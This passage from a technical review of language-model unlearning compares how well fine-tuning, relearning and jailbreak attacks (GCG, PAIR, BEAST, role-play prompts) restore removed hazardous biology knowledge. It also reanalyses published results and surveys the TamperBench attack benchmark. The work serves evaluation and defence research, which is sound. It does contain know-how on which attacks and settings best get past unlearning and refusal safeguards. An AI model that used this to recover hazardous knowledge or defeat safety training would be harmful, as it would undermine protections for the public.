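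In the twelve-method comparison, NPO resisted both relearning and optimised jailbreaks better than RMU. The experiments with repeated questions reversed that order, with a polite request to think again working against NPO but not against RMU. Pan and Wang's NPO models may differ from those in the earlier study, but their result shows that a method that resists relearning well in one test does not necessarily resist conversational prompts well in another.

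### A harder set of jailbreaks

RMU might have resisted these prompts only because they were weak. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) used stronger ones in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. Their benchmark, WMDP++, combines enhanced GCG with two attacks that use other language models to help write and judge the prompts. The benchmark score is the highest accuracy that any jailbreak reaches. They dropped another automated attack because its prompts often leaked clues or parts of the answer.

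The biology results below are in per cent. OrthoGrad is another recent unlearning method.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: before | After jailbreaks | MMLU | Zephyr-7B: before | After jailbreaks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 65.9 | – | 58.7 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 |
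| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 |

RMU held up best on both base models, and NPO and SimNPO again did worse. Damage to the model explains part of RMU's result on Llama, where it lost 20 points on MMLU. It also scored only 26% on 100 safe biology questions close to the forgotten topic, all of which the original model answered correctly. On Zephyr, RMU kept nearly all of its general ability and still scored lowest after jailbreaks, so damage to general ability can't be the whole explanation.

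The strength of the search may matter more. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% on an RMU version of Zephyr with enhanced GCG alone, while another group's attempt recovered nothing. Diamant and colleagues reached 36.4% with several attacks available. These results depend as much on how hard it was for each group to get its search working as on RMU itself.

Their attacks are all prompts, so there are no relearning scores to pair with them. The table does show that a jailbreak ranking can change greatly from one base model to another. When the five methods are ranked by accuracy after jailbreaks on each base model, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.1 (calculated for this report from the published figures). Leaving out SimNPO, which had unlearned only about half as much on Zephyr, raises it to 0.2. If jailbreak results on one base model hardly predict the results of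 the same jailbreaks on another, a relearning test is unlikely to predict them much better across base models.

### Invented authors

WMDP tests knowledge that a model learned from many documents during its original training. TOFU, another standard benchmark, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Since the authors don't exist, researchers first fine-tune a model on the full set and then make it forget some of them, usually 5% or 10%. The model learned these facts recently and from one small collection, so removing them may be a very different task from removing knowledge of biology. Relearning is different too, because the forget set contains the test questions.

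Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, report both attacks on TOFU for their own method, EUA. It relies on a quantity called free energy, which they compute at each step from the scores $z_v$ that the model gives to every possible next token:

$$E=-T\log\sum_{v}e^{z_v/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant, set to 1. Low energy means that at least some tokens have high scores, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model knows an answer. Training pushes the energy up on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. When the model is in use, the system averages the five highest energies in a reply and substitutes a refusal if the average passes a threshold.

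They measure forgetting with a combined score that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete forgetting. These are the results for a Llama model with three billion parameters:

| Authors to forget | Before attack | After jailbreak | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.858 |
| 10% | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.912 |

Relearning had a larger effect than jailbreaking in both rows, but both effects were small. The jailbreak consisted of two ready-made role-play prompts, written to get past the refusals of chat models. One includes an instruction to make up an answer if the model doesn't know, which doesn't help recover a fact. The relearning attack was a single pass through the forget set. Both attacks were weak, so withstanding them is little evidence that a method is robust, and one method can't show a correlation between resistance to relearning and resistance to jailbreaks.

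EUA's refusal step also makes the relearning result hard to interpret. The replies still scored highly as refusals after relearning, so the step was evidently still running, but anyone who can retrain the weights can also switch it off. The weights themselves did offer some protection, since the probability of the reworded correct answers rose only from 0.003 to 0.027 in the 10% setting.

Yang and colleagues also compared EUA with four systems that use instructions or filters to try to catch questions about the forgotten authors, without changing the model. These aren't strictly unlearning, but they make a useful control because all four run on identical weights. Before the attack, they caught between 72% and 97% of the relevant questions. Under jailbreak prompts adapted to the different systems, one that relies on examples of refusals fell from 78% to 31%, while a name filter stayed at 94%.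 An attacker who holds the weights can bypass all four equally easily. When the protection sits outside the model, resistance to jailbreaks can therefore vary widely with no difference in resistance to tampering.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, come closer to comparing several methods. They average the weights of different unlearned models, which saves repeated training runs, and check whether the averaged model is as robust as a conventionally tuned one. On TOFU, they plot the results of relearning and jailbreak attacks for GradDiff, for a weighted form of gradient ascent, and for LUNAR, which steers the model towards refusals. Averaging left the models robust to jailbreaks, but it sometimes improved and sometimes reduced their resistance to relearning.

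A change to the weights can thus affect one kind of resistance without visibly affecting the other. This is only weak evidence against a tight link, because if the jailbreaks rarely work on any of the models, resistance to them varies too little to show a correlation with resistance to relearning.

### Book text

*Distinguishable Deletion* compares six methods on MUSE-Books, the Harry Potter part of the MUSE benchmark. It tests them only under relearning, so its results can't be used to correlate resistance to relearning with resistance to jailbreaks. It uses the same kinds of verbatim and question scores as Yan and colleagues. The original model scored 99.6 on the verbatim measure and 58.3 on the question measure.

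| Method | Verbatim, before | Verbatim, after relearning | Questions, before | Questions, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 10.4 | 68.6 | 12.9 | 46.1 |
| RMU | 5.4 | 41.7 | 18.7 | 36.2 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 36.4 | 0 | 43.0 |
| SatImp | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 31.5 |
| WGD | 0 | 28.4 | 0 | 30.1 |
| EUA | 0 | 13.2 | 0 | 15.7 |

SatImp and WGD are variants of gradient ascent that weight some tokens more than others. The methods rank almost identically on the two scores after relearning, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (again calculated from the published figures).

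NPO was the least resistant of the six, and RMU recovered less than NPO on both scores. The twelve-method comparison found the opposite for biology. The difference in topic can't be the only reason, because Yan and colleagues used the same books and found RMU far easier to relearn than NPO. Their attack ran for a fixed number of steps, while the attack here made a single pass through the data to be forgotten. Each group also trained its own unlearned models.

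## Where the studies agree, where they conflict, and why

The opening section distinguished four things people may mean when they call relearning and jailbreaking related. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

The best-supported claim is that fine-tuning recovers at least as much unlearned knowledge as jailbreaks. Che and colleagues tested both on 65 unlearned models. On 64 of those models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the best of five jailbreaks. The exceptions in other studies involve very brief fine-tuning, such as training Łucki and colleagues' NPO model on five examples.

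Tampering and jailbreaks can both work on the same model, but they don't both work on every model. Of the eight models that Che and colleagues picked as the best from each method, all gained at least 8 points from the strongest tampering attack, but five gained 2 points or less from the best jailbreak.

The evidence is mixed on whether a defence against relearning also helps against jailbreaks, or the reverse. SAM, IRM and TAR helped against both in the twelve-method comparison, and LAT didn't reliably help against either. Most of the positive results come from one research group and one unlearned topic, and SAM lost much of its effect on relearning when Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned for longer.

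The claim that models rank similarly under the two attacks has the weakest support, and the two largest studies disagree about it.

### The disagreement

Che and colleagues fine-tuned models on either biology papers ("adversarial" attacks) or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles (a "benign" attack). Models that recovered more unlearned knowledge under benign fine-tuning also tended to recover more under jailbreaks. The same was true of pruning, which deletes the least important 15% of the weights, and of directly disturbing the activations. Adversarial fine-tuning recovered more than any of these, but they don't include it among the attacks they recommend as predictors. They also ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the differences between models. The largest pattern separated adversarial fine-tuning from all the other attacks.

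Fan and colleagues report almost the opposite. In their comparison, resistance to jailbreaks follows resistance to in-domain relearning more closely than resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Each result may hold for the models and attacks tested, but they can't both hold in general.

### A worked example with eight methods

Che and colleagues report scores for the best model from each of their eight methods, so readers can check how closely the two kinds of recovery match. Each gap in the table is the difference from the model's score before any attack.

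| Method | Before | Best jailbreak | Best tampering | Jailbreak gap | Tampering gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
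| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The tampering column gives the score for the best of six attacks, including pruning, activation disturbances and benign fine-tuning, so it measures relearning only approximately. The scores are also rounded to two decimals, so a jailbreak gap of 0.01 could be almost anything between 0 and 0.02.

With $x$ for the jailbreak gap and $y$ for the tampering gap, both in percentage points, the means are 4.5 and 33.6. Pearson's correlation is then

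$$r=\frac{\sum (x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar x)^2\,\sum (y-\bar y)^2}}=\frac{160.5}{\sqrt{158.0\times 961.9}}\approx 0.41$$

The apparent moderate link comes entirely from two models, ELM and TAR. ELM adds 127.1 to the sum in the correlation's numerator because it has the largest gap under both attacks. TAR adds 89.7 because it has the smallest tampering gap and one of the smallest jailbreak gaps. The other six models together contribute −56.3. The correlation falls to 0.07 without ELM and to −0.62 without both.

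Leaving out TAR is reasonable because that model could barely write. ELM is a working model that is weak against both attacks, so leaving it out only shows how much the result depends on it. The sample is too small to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.41 to 0.87 for all eight models and from −0.95 to 0.38 for the six left without TAR and ELM.

Across the eight unlearning methods, accuracy after jailbreaks and accuracy after tampering have a Spearman rank correlation of −0.16. Lower accuracy means the method resisted the attack better. GradDiff is the best of the eight against jailbreaks but second worst against tampering, while RMU is among the worst against jailbreaks but second best against tampering.

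### Possible causes of the conflict

Only one of the eight methods that Che and colleagues tested, GradDiff, is output-based. Fan and colleagues tested five output-based methods, which account for much of the apparent correlation. The studies have six methods in common and agree about the two extremes, with ELM doing badly under both attacks and TAR doing well. They disagree about GradDiff. Fan and colleagues count it among the methods that best resist relearning, but in the table above it recovers 42 points, compared with 31 for RMU.

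Che and colleagues' 65 models include some checkpoints saved early in unlearning. The original model scored 0.70, so a checkpoint that has fallen only to 0.65 can regain only about 5 points under any attack, while a finished model at 0.26 can regain up to 44. Including both early checkpoints and finished models makes the recovery gaps for all attacks rise together, even if the finished methods rank quite differently under each attack. This may be part of the reason why, in the principal component analysis, three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across all the attacks. But it doesn't explain why benign fine-tuning was a better predictor than adversarial fine-tuning, because early checkpoints limit the gaps from adversarial fine-tuning at least as much.

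Che and colleagues' weighting by unlearning score reduces the influence of early checkpoints but also nearly removes TAR. Applying their weights to all eight models raises the correlation only from 0.41 to 0.46, but without ELM, the weights change it from 0.07 to −0.34. With ELM excluded, TAR is the main remaining support for a link between jailbreaks and relearning, and Fan and colleagues give it full weight.

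Che and colleagues correlate gains in accuracy, or recovery gaps. Fan and colleagues appear to plot accuracy after the attack, although they use gaps for their overall ranking. On the eight models above, Pearson's correlation is 0.41 for the gaps and 0.26 for post-attack accuracy, so the choice of measure alone affects the result.

The studies used different prompt searches. Fan and colleagues used enhanced GCG, which gained 24 points on Łucki and colleagues' RMU model. Che and colleagues used ordinary GCG and four other attacks, and their RMU model gained only 8 points. Replacing the 8 in the table with 24 lowers the correlation from 0.41 to 0.17, because RMU has the second-smallest tampering gap. A stronger search against RMU would therefore widen the disagreement unless the relearning results changed too.

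**Length of fine-tuning.** The attacks that fine-tune on unrelated data differ greatly in length, with 400 examples for Che and colleagues and 8,000 for Fan and colleagues. The in-domain attacks are closer, since one of Che and colleagues' runs uses 400 forget-set examples at the same learning rate as Fan and colleagues' relearning attack. Che and colleagues write that every run stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples, but they also list runs of 50 steps and 400 examples. They report the best result from several runs, which makes their adversarial attack stronger than any single run.

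After the best tampering attack, seven of the eight models score between 0.57 and 0.71, and the original model scores 0.71. When an attack restores nearly all the lost accuracy, the tampering gap mostly reflects how low a model started, so it is weak evidence of which models resist better. Among those seven models, the correlation between starting accuracy and tampering gap is −0.73.

Ceiling effects could explain both findings, because an attack separates models best when it succeeds on some and fails on others. In Che and colleagues' study, that attack may have been benign fine-tuning, because the adversarial attacks succeeded on almost every model. In Fan and colleagues' study, it may have been in-domain relearning, because unrelated fine-tuning restored less of what had been unlearned and the set of models included several methods built to withstand relearning. If this explanation is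 right, how well an attack separates models depends on how close it comes to restoring everything, and the subject of the training text matters mainly because it affects that.

This, together with the different mix of methods, seems the most likely explanation, but it is still a conjecture. Both groups have released their models. Running each group's attacks on the other's models and recording accuracy after every few steps would show whether the best predictor changes with attack strength.

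### Which data count as in-domain?

The two studies also draw the line between related and unrelated data in different places.

| Fine-tuning data | Subject | Form | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology forget set | Forgotten topic | Scientific prose | "Adversarial" (Che), "in-domain" (Fan) |
| Biology retain set | Neighbouring topic | Scientific prose | "Adversarial" (Che) |
| WikiText | General | Encyclopaedia prose | "Benign" (Che) |
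| GSM8K, SST-2, MNLI | Unrelated | Short tasks with answers | "Out-of-domain" (Fan) |

WikiText covers different subjects from the forget set, but both are continuous prose. The tasks that Fan and colleagues used differ from the forget set in both subject and form. If form matters, "benign" and "out-of-domain" fine-tuning are different attacks, and the two studies may conflict less than these labels suggest.

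Yoon and colleagues argue that form matters more than subject. They measure the similarity of two texts by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of changes and $|s|$ is the length of a text. In their experiment with invented authors, questions asking for *other* authors' full names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions. Different questions about the *same* authors had a similarity of only 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author questions restored none of the names, however long the relearning ran. The questions with the same form restored them within a few steps.

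To find out why, the researchers divided each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and the name. Unlearning raised the loss on the template more than on the name. Relearning on the same template made it probable again, and the model then produced the name too. When they paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, so that it no longer had a single template, relearning after 50 unlearning steps recovered nothing.

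This is good evidence for questions with a fixed form, but weaker evidence for hazardous biology, where the forget set is scientific prose and the test is multiple choice. The two share no answer template that relearning could restore. Yoon and colleagues also computed the similarity for the three sets of relearning text that an earlier benchmark had used with WMDP. From the most to the least relevant set, the averages were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18, which is a small range on which to base an explanation.

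The boundary is doubtful even without the argument about form. *BLUR* (2025), the benchmark that Yoon and colleagues reanalysed, found that text with little relevance to the forgotten subject still restored some knowledge for every dataset and method it tested. In Fan and colleagues' smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO model's biology accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.69 after training on biology and to 0.70 after training on MNLI, which is unrelated to biology. The RMU model's accuracy rose from 0.32 to 0.79 after training on biology, but only to 0.35 after training on MNLI. The same unrelated data can therefore restore as much accuracy as in-domain data for one unlearning method and very little for another.

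### Damage as a common cause

Over-forgetting is one possible reason for that difference. Before the attacks, the NPO version of Qwen scored zero on arithmetic problems and 0.14 on a test of following instructions, while the RMU version scored 0.90 and 0.45. Unrelated training may have repaired the NPO model's general ability to answer questions and restored its biology knowledge as a side effect, whereas the RMU model had little to repair. Over-forgetting can't fully explain the difference, because the RMU model in the LessWrong post recovered most of its biology knowledge after training on arithmetic.

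A damaged model can resist prompts without having lost the knowledge. Che and colleagues' GradDiff model scored 0.13 on a test that grades written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. The best jailbreak gained 2 points on it, but tampering gained 42. TAR was just as damaged (0.12) but resisted both attacks. Over-forgetting can therefore weaken the correlation between jailbreak resistance and relearning resistance when fine-tuning repairs the model, or strengthen it when the fine-tuning is too short or the damage too deep for repair.

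Fan and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. They describe seven methods as relatively resistant to jailbreaks: GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO with SAM, NPO with IRM, TAR and IDK+AP. Before any attack, all seven had an entailment score (the share of written answers that contain the correct one) of 7% or less. RMU, RR, RMU with LAT and ELM, which resisted jailbreaks poorly, scored between 16% and 38%. A model's ability to write the answer before an attack predicts the jailbreak result quite well. A low score may mean that the model has forgotten more, or only that it can't write a usable answer.

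Standard measures don't reliably separate these cases. *ReLearn* (2025) points out that gradient ascent can produce endless repetition that still scores well on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. The paper recommends checking that a reply is relevant and fluent as well as free of the forgotten content.

Some of the apparent recovery in jailbreak studies may be a return to answering in the expected format. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* reports that rewording a question or adding five worked examples can raise accuracy more than tenfold. On a four-option test, where guessing would score about 25%, that is possible only if accuracy started below 10%. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer or avoided the right one.

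Damage doesn't explain every case of resistance. In Che and colleagues' tests, RR, RepNoise and PB&J wrote almost as well as the original model, yet jailbreaks gained no more than 2 points on them. Repairing the damaged models before a jailbreak wouldn't isolate the effect of the damage, because the training that restores fluency may also restore the forgotten knowledge.

### Testing whether the knowledge is still there

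The simplest reason to expect a link was that unlearning hides knowledge that both attacks can reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether the knowledge remains. They start from a strict definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the fact is gone only when

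$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the unlearned weights should look the same whichever answer had been true.

Nobody can directly calculate how much knowledge remains in a large model after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger test for it with held-out facts. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining may undo whatever was hiding the knowledge, but it shouldn't teach the model the facts in the test.

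They applied this to Llama 3 8B with GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The subjects included the dates of historical events, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They considered only unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, which rules out severe damage. The measure was

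$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so most of the knowledge was still there, although the rate somewhat overstates how much. Random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is 80% of the original's margin over guessing.

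All three methods in the experiment left most of the knowledge in the model, which supports the hidden-knowledge explanation of why both attacks can work. It also weakens the case for a correlation between resistance to relearning and resistance to jailbreaks, because that case depends on models differing mainly in how much knowledge they have left. Differences in robustness between such methods must instead come largely from how they hide knowledge, and a method that hides it well from prompts may hide it badly from fine-tuning. The experiment didn't include NPO, TAR or ELM, and some of them may remove more.

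Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on randomly generated birthdays, which they first had to teach the model. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts added this way than on knowledge from the original training. Results on TOFU's invented authors may therefore make unlearning look safer than it is for hazardous knowledge.

A model retrained without the forget set would be a better comparison. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. In one experiment, they made a classifier unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, then fine-tuned it on the pictures it was meant to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50% after unlearning, and fine-tuning raised it to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods. A classifier retrained without those pictures also scored about 50% but stayed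 there after the same fine-tuning, so the recovery must have come from traces that unlearning left behind.

The unusual pictures were essential to the test because a classifier recognises typical aeroplanes whether or not it has seen those particular images. A high score on typical images therefore doesn't show whether the classifier remembers them.

Methods that moved the weights further from the original model's were more resistant to relearning. One simple method, which adds random noise to all the weights and then trains on the retain set, was among the most resistant. The method that RR is based on changed the weights little and was easy to reverse. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

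Distance from the original weights could protect against relearning without protecting against jailbreaks, because fine-tuning has to move the weights back towards a working solution, while a prompt leaves them unchanged. Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment can't test this because it used image classifiers, which take no prompts. Measuring the distance for the twelve language-model methods and comparing it with their results under both attacks would test it.

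### Can an attack teach the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that an attack may add knowledge instead of recovering it. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although it had no knowledge of the invented authors to recover. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model pick the right option.

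Hu and colleagues require that the relearning text not reveal the test answers, but training on other questions can still raise the score through such patterns. Deeb and Roger set a stricter condition, that the training facts must not help a model that never learned the test facts, and they checked it for their random birthdays. Siddiqui and colleagues' retrained classifier directly controls for the same problem. The objection is therefore much stronger against TOFU scores than against the claim that unlearning generally leaves knowledge behind.

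Feng and colleagues make a similar case against optimised prompts. They estimate the information needed to give the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions, and compare it with the capacity of a 100-token prefix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens:

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\ \text{bits},\qquad 100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500\ \text{bits}$$

The prefix is long enough to hold the answers, but Łucki and colleagues optimised it on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. It could therefore hardly encode the answers to more than a thousand other questions, though it might exploit a general pattern in the options.

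Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP biology test, then used that model and seven of the test questions to search for a prefix. The prefix raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prefix may also have helped the model use what it already knew. Testing a prefix found with the ordinary model would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

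In their experiments, format affected both attacks. Relearning usually needed fewer examples when its data matched the format of the unlearning data. Enhanced GCG nearly restored the original accuracy when the test compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but helped little when the model had to write out the answer. Fan and colleagues' jailbreak scores are also based on answer letters, so the correlation they describe may partly reflect how easily each model goes back to picking the right letter.

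New learning during fine-tuning is a bigger problem for claims about how much an attack recovers than for claims about how models rank. If every model learned the same amount, all the recovery gaps would grow equally and the correlation would stay the same. The correlation would change if damaged models learned less than working ones, because damage would then lower both the relearning and jailbreak scores.

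## Whether one robustness test can stand in for the other

Whether a relearning test can replace a jailbreak test, or the reverse, depends on what the evaluator wants from it. An evaluator might want to rank unlearning methods, to predict how much a jailbreak will recover from a particular model, or to set a cautious upper estimate of what jailbreaks could recover. Ranking and prediction work only if the two kinds of recovery rise and fall together across models, and that correlation is unstable. An upper estimate needs less. Let $J$ be a model's accuracy after the best jailbreak, $T$ its accuracy after fine-tuning, and $L$ the highest accuracy the evaluator will accept. Then

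$$J\le T\ \text{ and }\ T\le L\quad\Longrightarrow\quad J\le L$$

This needs no correlation across models, but it works in only one direction. When $T$ is above $L$, $J$ may still be below it.

The weak point is the assumption that $J\le T$, which comes from observation. Fine-tuning did at least as well as published jailbreaks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested, but it did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on only 60. They also tested nine chat models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. On these, tampering generally didn't beat Cascade, a jailbreak that works through a conversation of several turns. This shows that the upper estimate can be too low when real attackers use a kind of prompt that the tester left out. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is weaker than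 conversation, because the tampering attacks allowed only a single exchange.

An upper estimate can also be too high to be useful. For the best model from each of Che and colleagues' eight methods, accuracy after the strongest tampering attack was on average 29 points higher than accuracy after the best jailbreak. The original model scored 0.70 without any attack, and an evaluator could have used that score as the upper estimate without fine-tuning anything. For seven of the eight models, the tampering test would have lowered this estimate by at most 13 points.

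### A pass mark of 0.40

Suppose an evaluator accepts a model only if its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions is at most 0.40 after an attack, a threshold chosen here for illustration. All eight models pass under jailbreaks, although RMU with LAT scores 0.39, which is below the threshold by less than the sampling error. Only TAR passes under tampering, with a score of 0.36.

An evaluator who ran only the jailbreaks would approve all eight, including ELM, which tampering brings back to 0.71. If the developer then published the weights, seven of those approvals would be wrong.

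An evaluator who ran only the tampering attacks would make a different mistake by approving TAR and rejecting RR. TAR resisted jailbreaks no better than RR: its accuracy after jailbreaks was 0.29, while RR's stayed at 0.28 under every jailbreak. TAR can also barely write, whereas RR writes almost as well as the original model. If users can only prompt the model, choosing TAR would therefore give up nearly all fluency and gain no resistance to these jailbreaks.

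If the evaluator also requires fluent writing, TAR and GradDiff drop out. Six models then pass the jailbreak test and none passes the tampering test. The result also depends on where the evaluator sets the limit:

| Highest accuracy allowed | Pass under jailbreaks | Pass under tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 of 8 | None |
| 0.35 | 6 of 8 | None |
| 0.40 | 8 of 8 | TAR |
| 0.60 | 8 of 8 | TAR, RMU |
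| 0.65 | 8 of 8 | TAR, RMU, RMU + LAT, PB&J, RepNoise |

The two tests don't agree at any limit in the table. At each one, all eight models get the same result on at least one of the tests. Both tests separate passing models from failing ones only at limits from 0.36 to just under 0.39, where TAR is still the only model that passes under tampering.

### What tampering results add to a prediction

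Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results help predict jailbreak success when the evaluator already has some jailbreak results. They fitted linear regressions that use a model's accuracy gains under a few attacks to predict its largest gain under any of six prompt attacks. To imitate an evaluator who receives a model made by an unfamiliar method, they held out the models from one unlearning method at a time and predicted those models' results.

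When four attacks were used as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.77 without tampering attacks and 0.83 when they were allowed. Allowing them also raised $R^2$, roughly the share of variation that the prediction explains, by 0.05 to 0.1 across predictor sets of different sizes.

Part of this improvement may come from how they made the comparison. For each number of predictors, they compared the best set of prompt attacks alone with the best set of any kind. They held out one prompt attack at a time, leaving five others, so there are only five ways to choose a set of four. Adding the six tampering attacks raises the number of possible sets to 330. Because these include the original five, the best of the 330 can't do worse than the best of the five, and it will often do better by luck.

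Che and colleagues think their figure is more likely to be too low. But the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are similar gradient-guided searches, and their results have a correlation of 0.88. When one is held out, the other remains among the predictors as a close substitute, which a new kind of jailbreak might not have. This would tend to make the figure too high, and the published results don't show which bias is larger.

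The next table lists the five sets of three attacks with the smallest prediction errors. PAIR uses another language model to propose and improve prompts, and BEAST searches for probable-looking text without gradients. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small add-on set of weights, here on biology papers. The embedding attack changes the numbers that represent the prompt's words.

| Attacks used as predictors | Typical error, percentage points | $R^2$ |
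|---|---|---|
| BEAST, PAIR, embedding attack | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Hand-written prompt, AutoPrompt, LoRA fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| BEAST, AutoPrompt, LoRA fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| GCG, PAIR, benign fine-tuning | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| Hand-written prompt, embedding attack, LoRA fine-tuning | 4.7 | 0.69 |

All five sets contain at least one tampering attack and at least one prompt attack, which Che and colleagues take as support for using a mixture. But 200 of the 220 possible sets include a tampering attack, so five sets picked at random would all include one about 62% of the time. The errors are too similar to identify a best set, and the set with the smallest error has the lowest $R^2$. An error of 4.5 points is large for this purpose because the best jailbreak gained 4.5 points on average across the eight selected models, with a range from 1 to 14.

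Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of how well each prompt attack works, rather than only the strongest, probably because prompt attacks resemble one another. Their results correlate with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so one jailbreak already predicts another well. Che and colleagues suggest that tampering exploits different mechanisms, which would make it more informative about the worst case than about a typical jailbreak.

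The choice of questions also limits prediction. Che and colleagues tried to predict scores on a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute, after allowing for each model's WMDP accuracy. All the tampering attacks except pruning and benign fine-tuning were weak predictors.

### Cost, and how much the settings matter

Tampering has a practical advantage because a single attack takes little compute. Che and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes each attack needed. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradients for changing the prompt, activations or weights.

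| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding attack | 600 | 600 |
| Attack on inner activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, each kind | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The fine-tuning figures are probably too low, because the same paper lists runs of up to 50 steps. One pass can also process much more text than another, and the zero for hand-written prompts leaves out the time spent writing them. Even so, a 50-step fine-tuning run needs about a hundredth as many forward passes as the shortest GCG search.

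Much of this advantage disappears if the evaluator has to search for the settings that make the fine-tuning attack strongest. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran such searches on 21 open-weight models. For most of the nine attacks, they made 40 attempts per model, varying the learning rate, the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024) and the prompt format. That is at most 40,960 training steps for one attack on one model. A thorough prompt search would also have to try several settings, so the comparison with GCG is not entirely fair.

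*TamperBench* studies models trained to refuse harmful requests and does not test unlearning. Its figures therefore don't directly measure how much forgotten knowledge returns, but they show how strongly a fine-tuning result can depend on the attack. The measure, StrongREJECT, grades replies to harmful requests from 0 for a harmless reply to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful one. Hossain and colleagues count only attacks that reduce the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that rule, the strongest attack on one model would be one that cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but is much less capable.

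The clearest example is Booster, a defence that trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves little. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which 2% of the data was harmful. The defended model scored 0.07 after that attack, which an evaluator could take to mean it was almost immune, but at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack, which could make it seem almost undefended.

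The amount of data mattered less. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from around 0.63 to around 0.7.

All 21 models, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR did slightly better than its undefended base model, with a worst score 0.12 lower, but it got only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In the abstract of an earlier version of *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence, but in the later abstract they say that current defences largely fail under searches of this kind.

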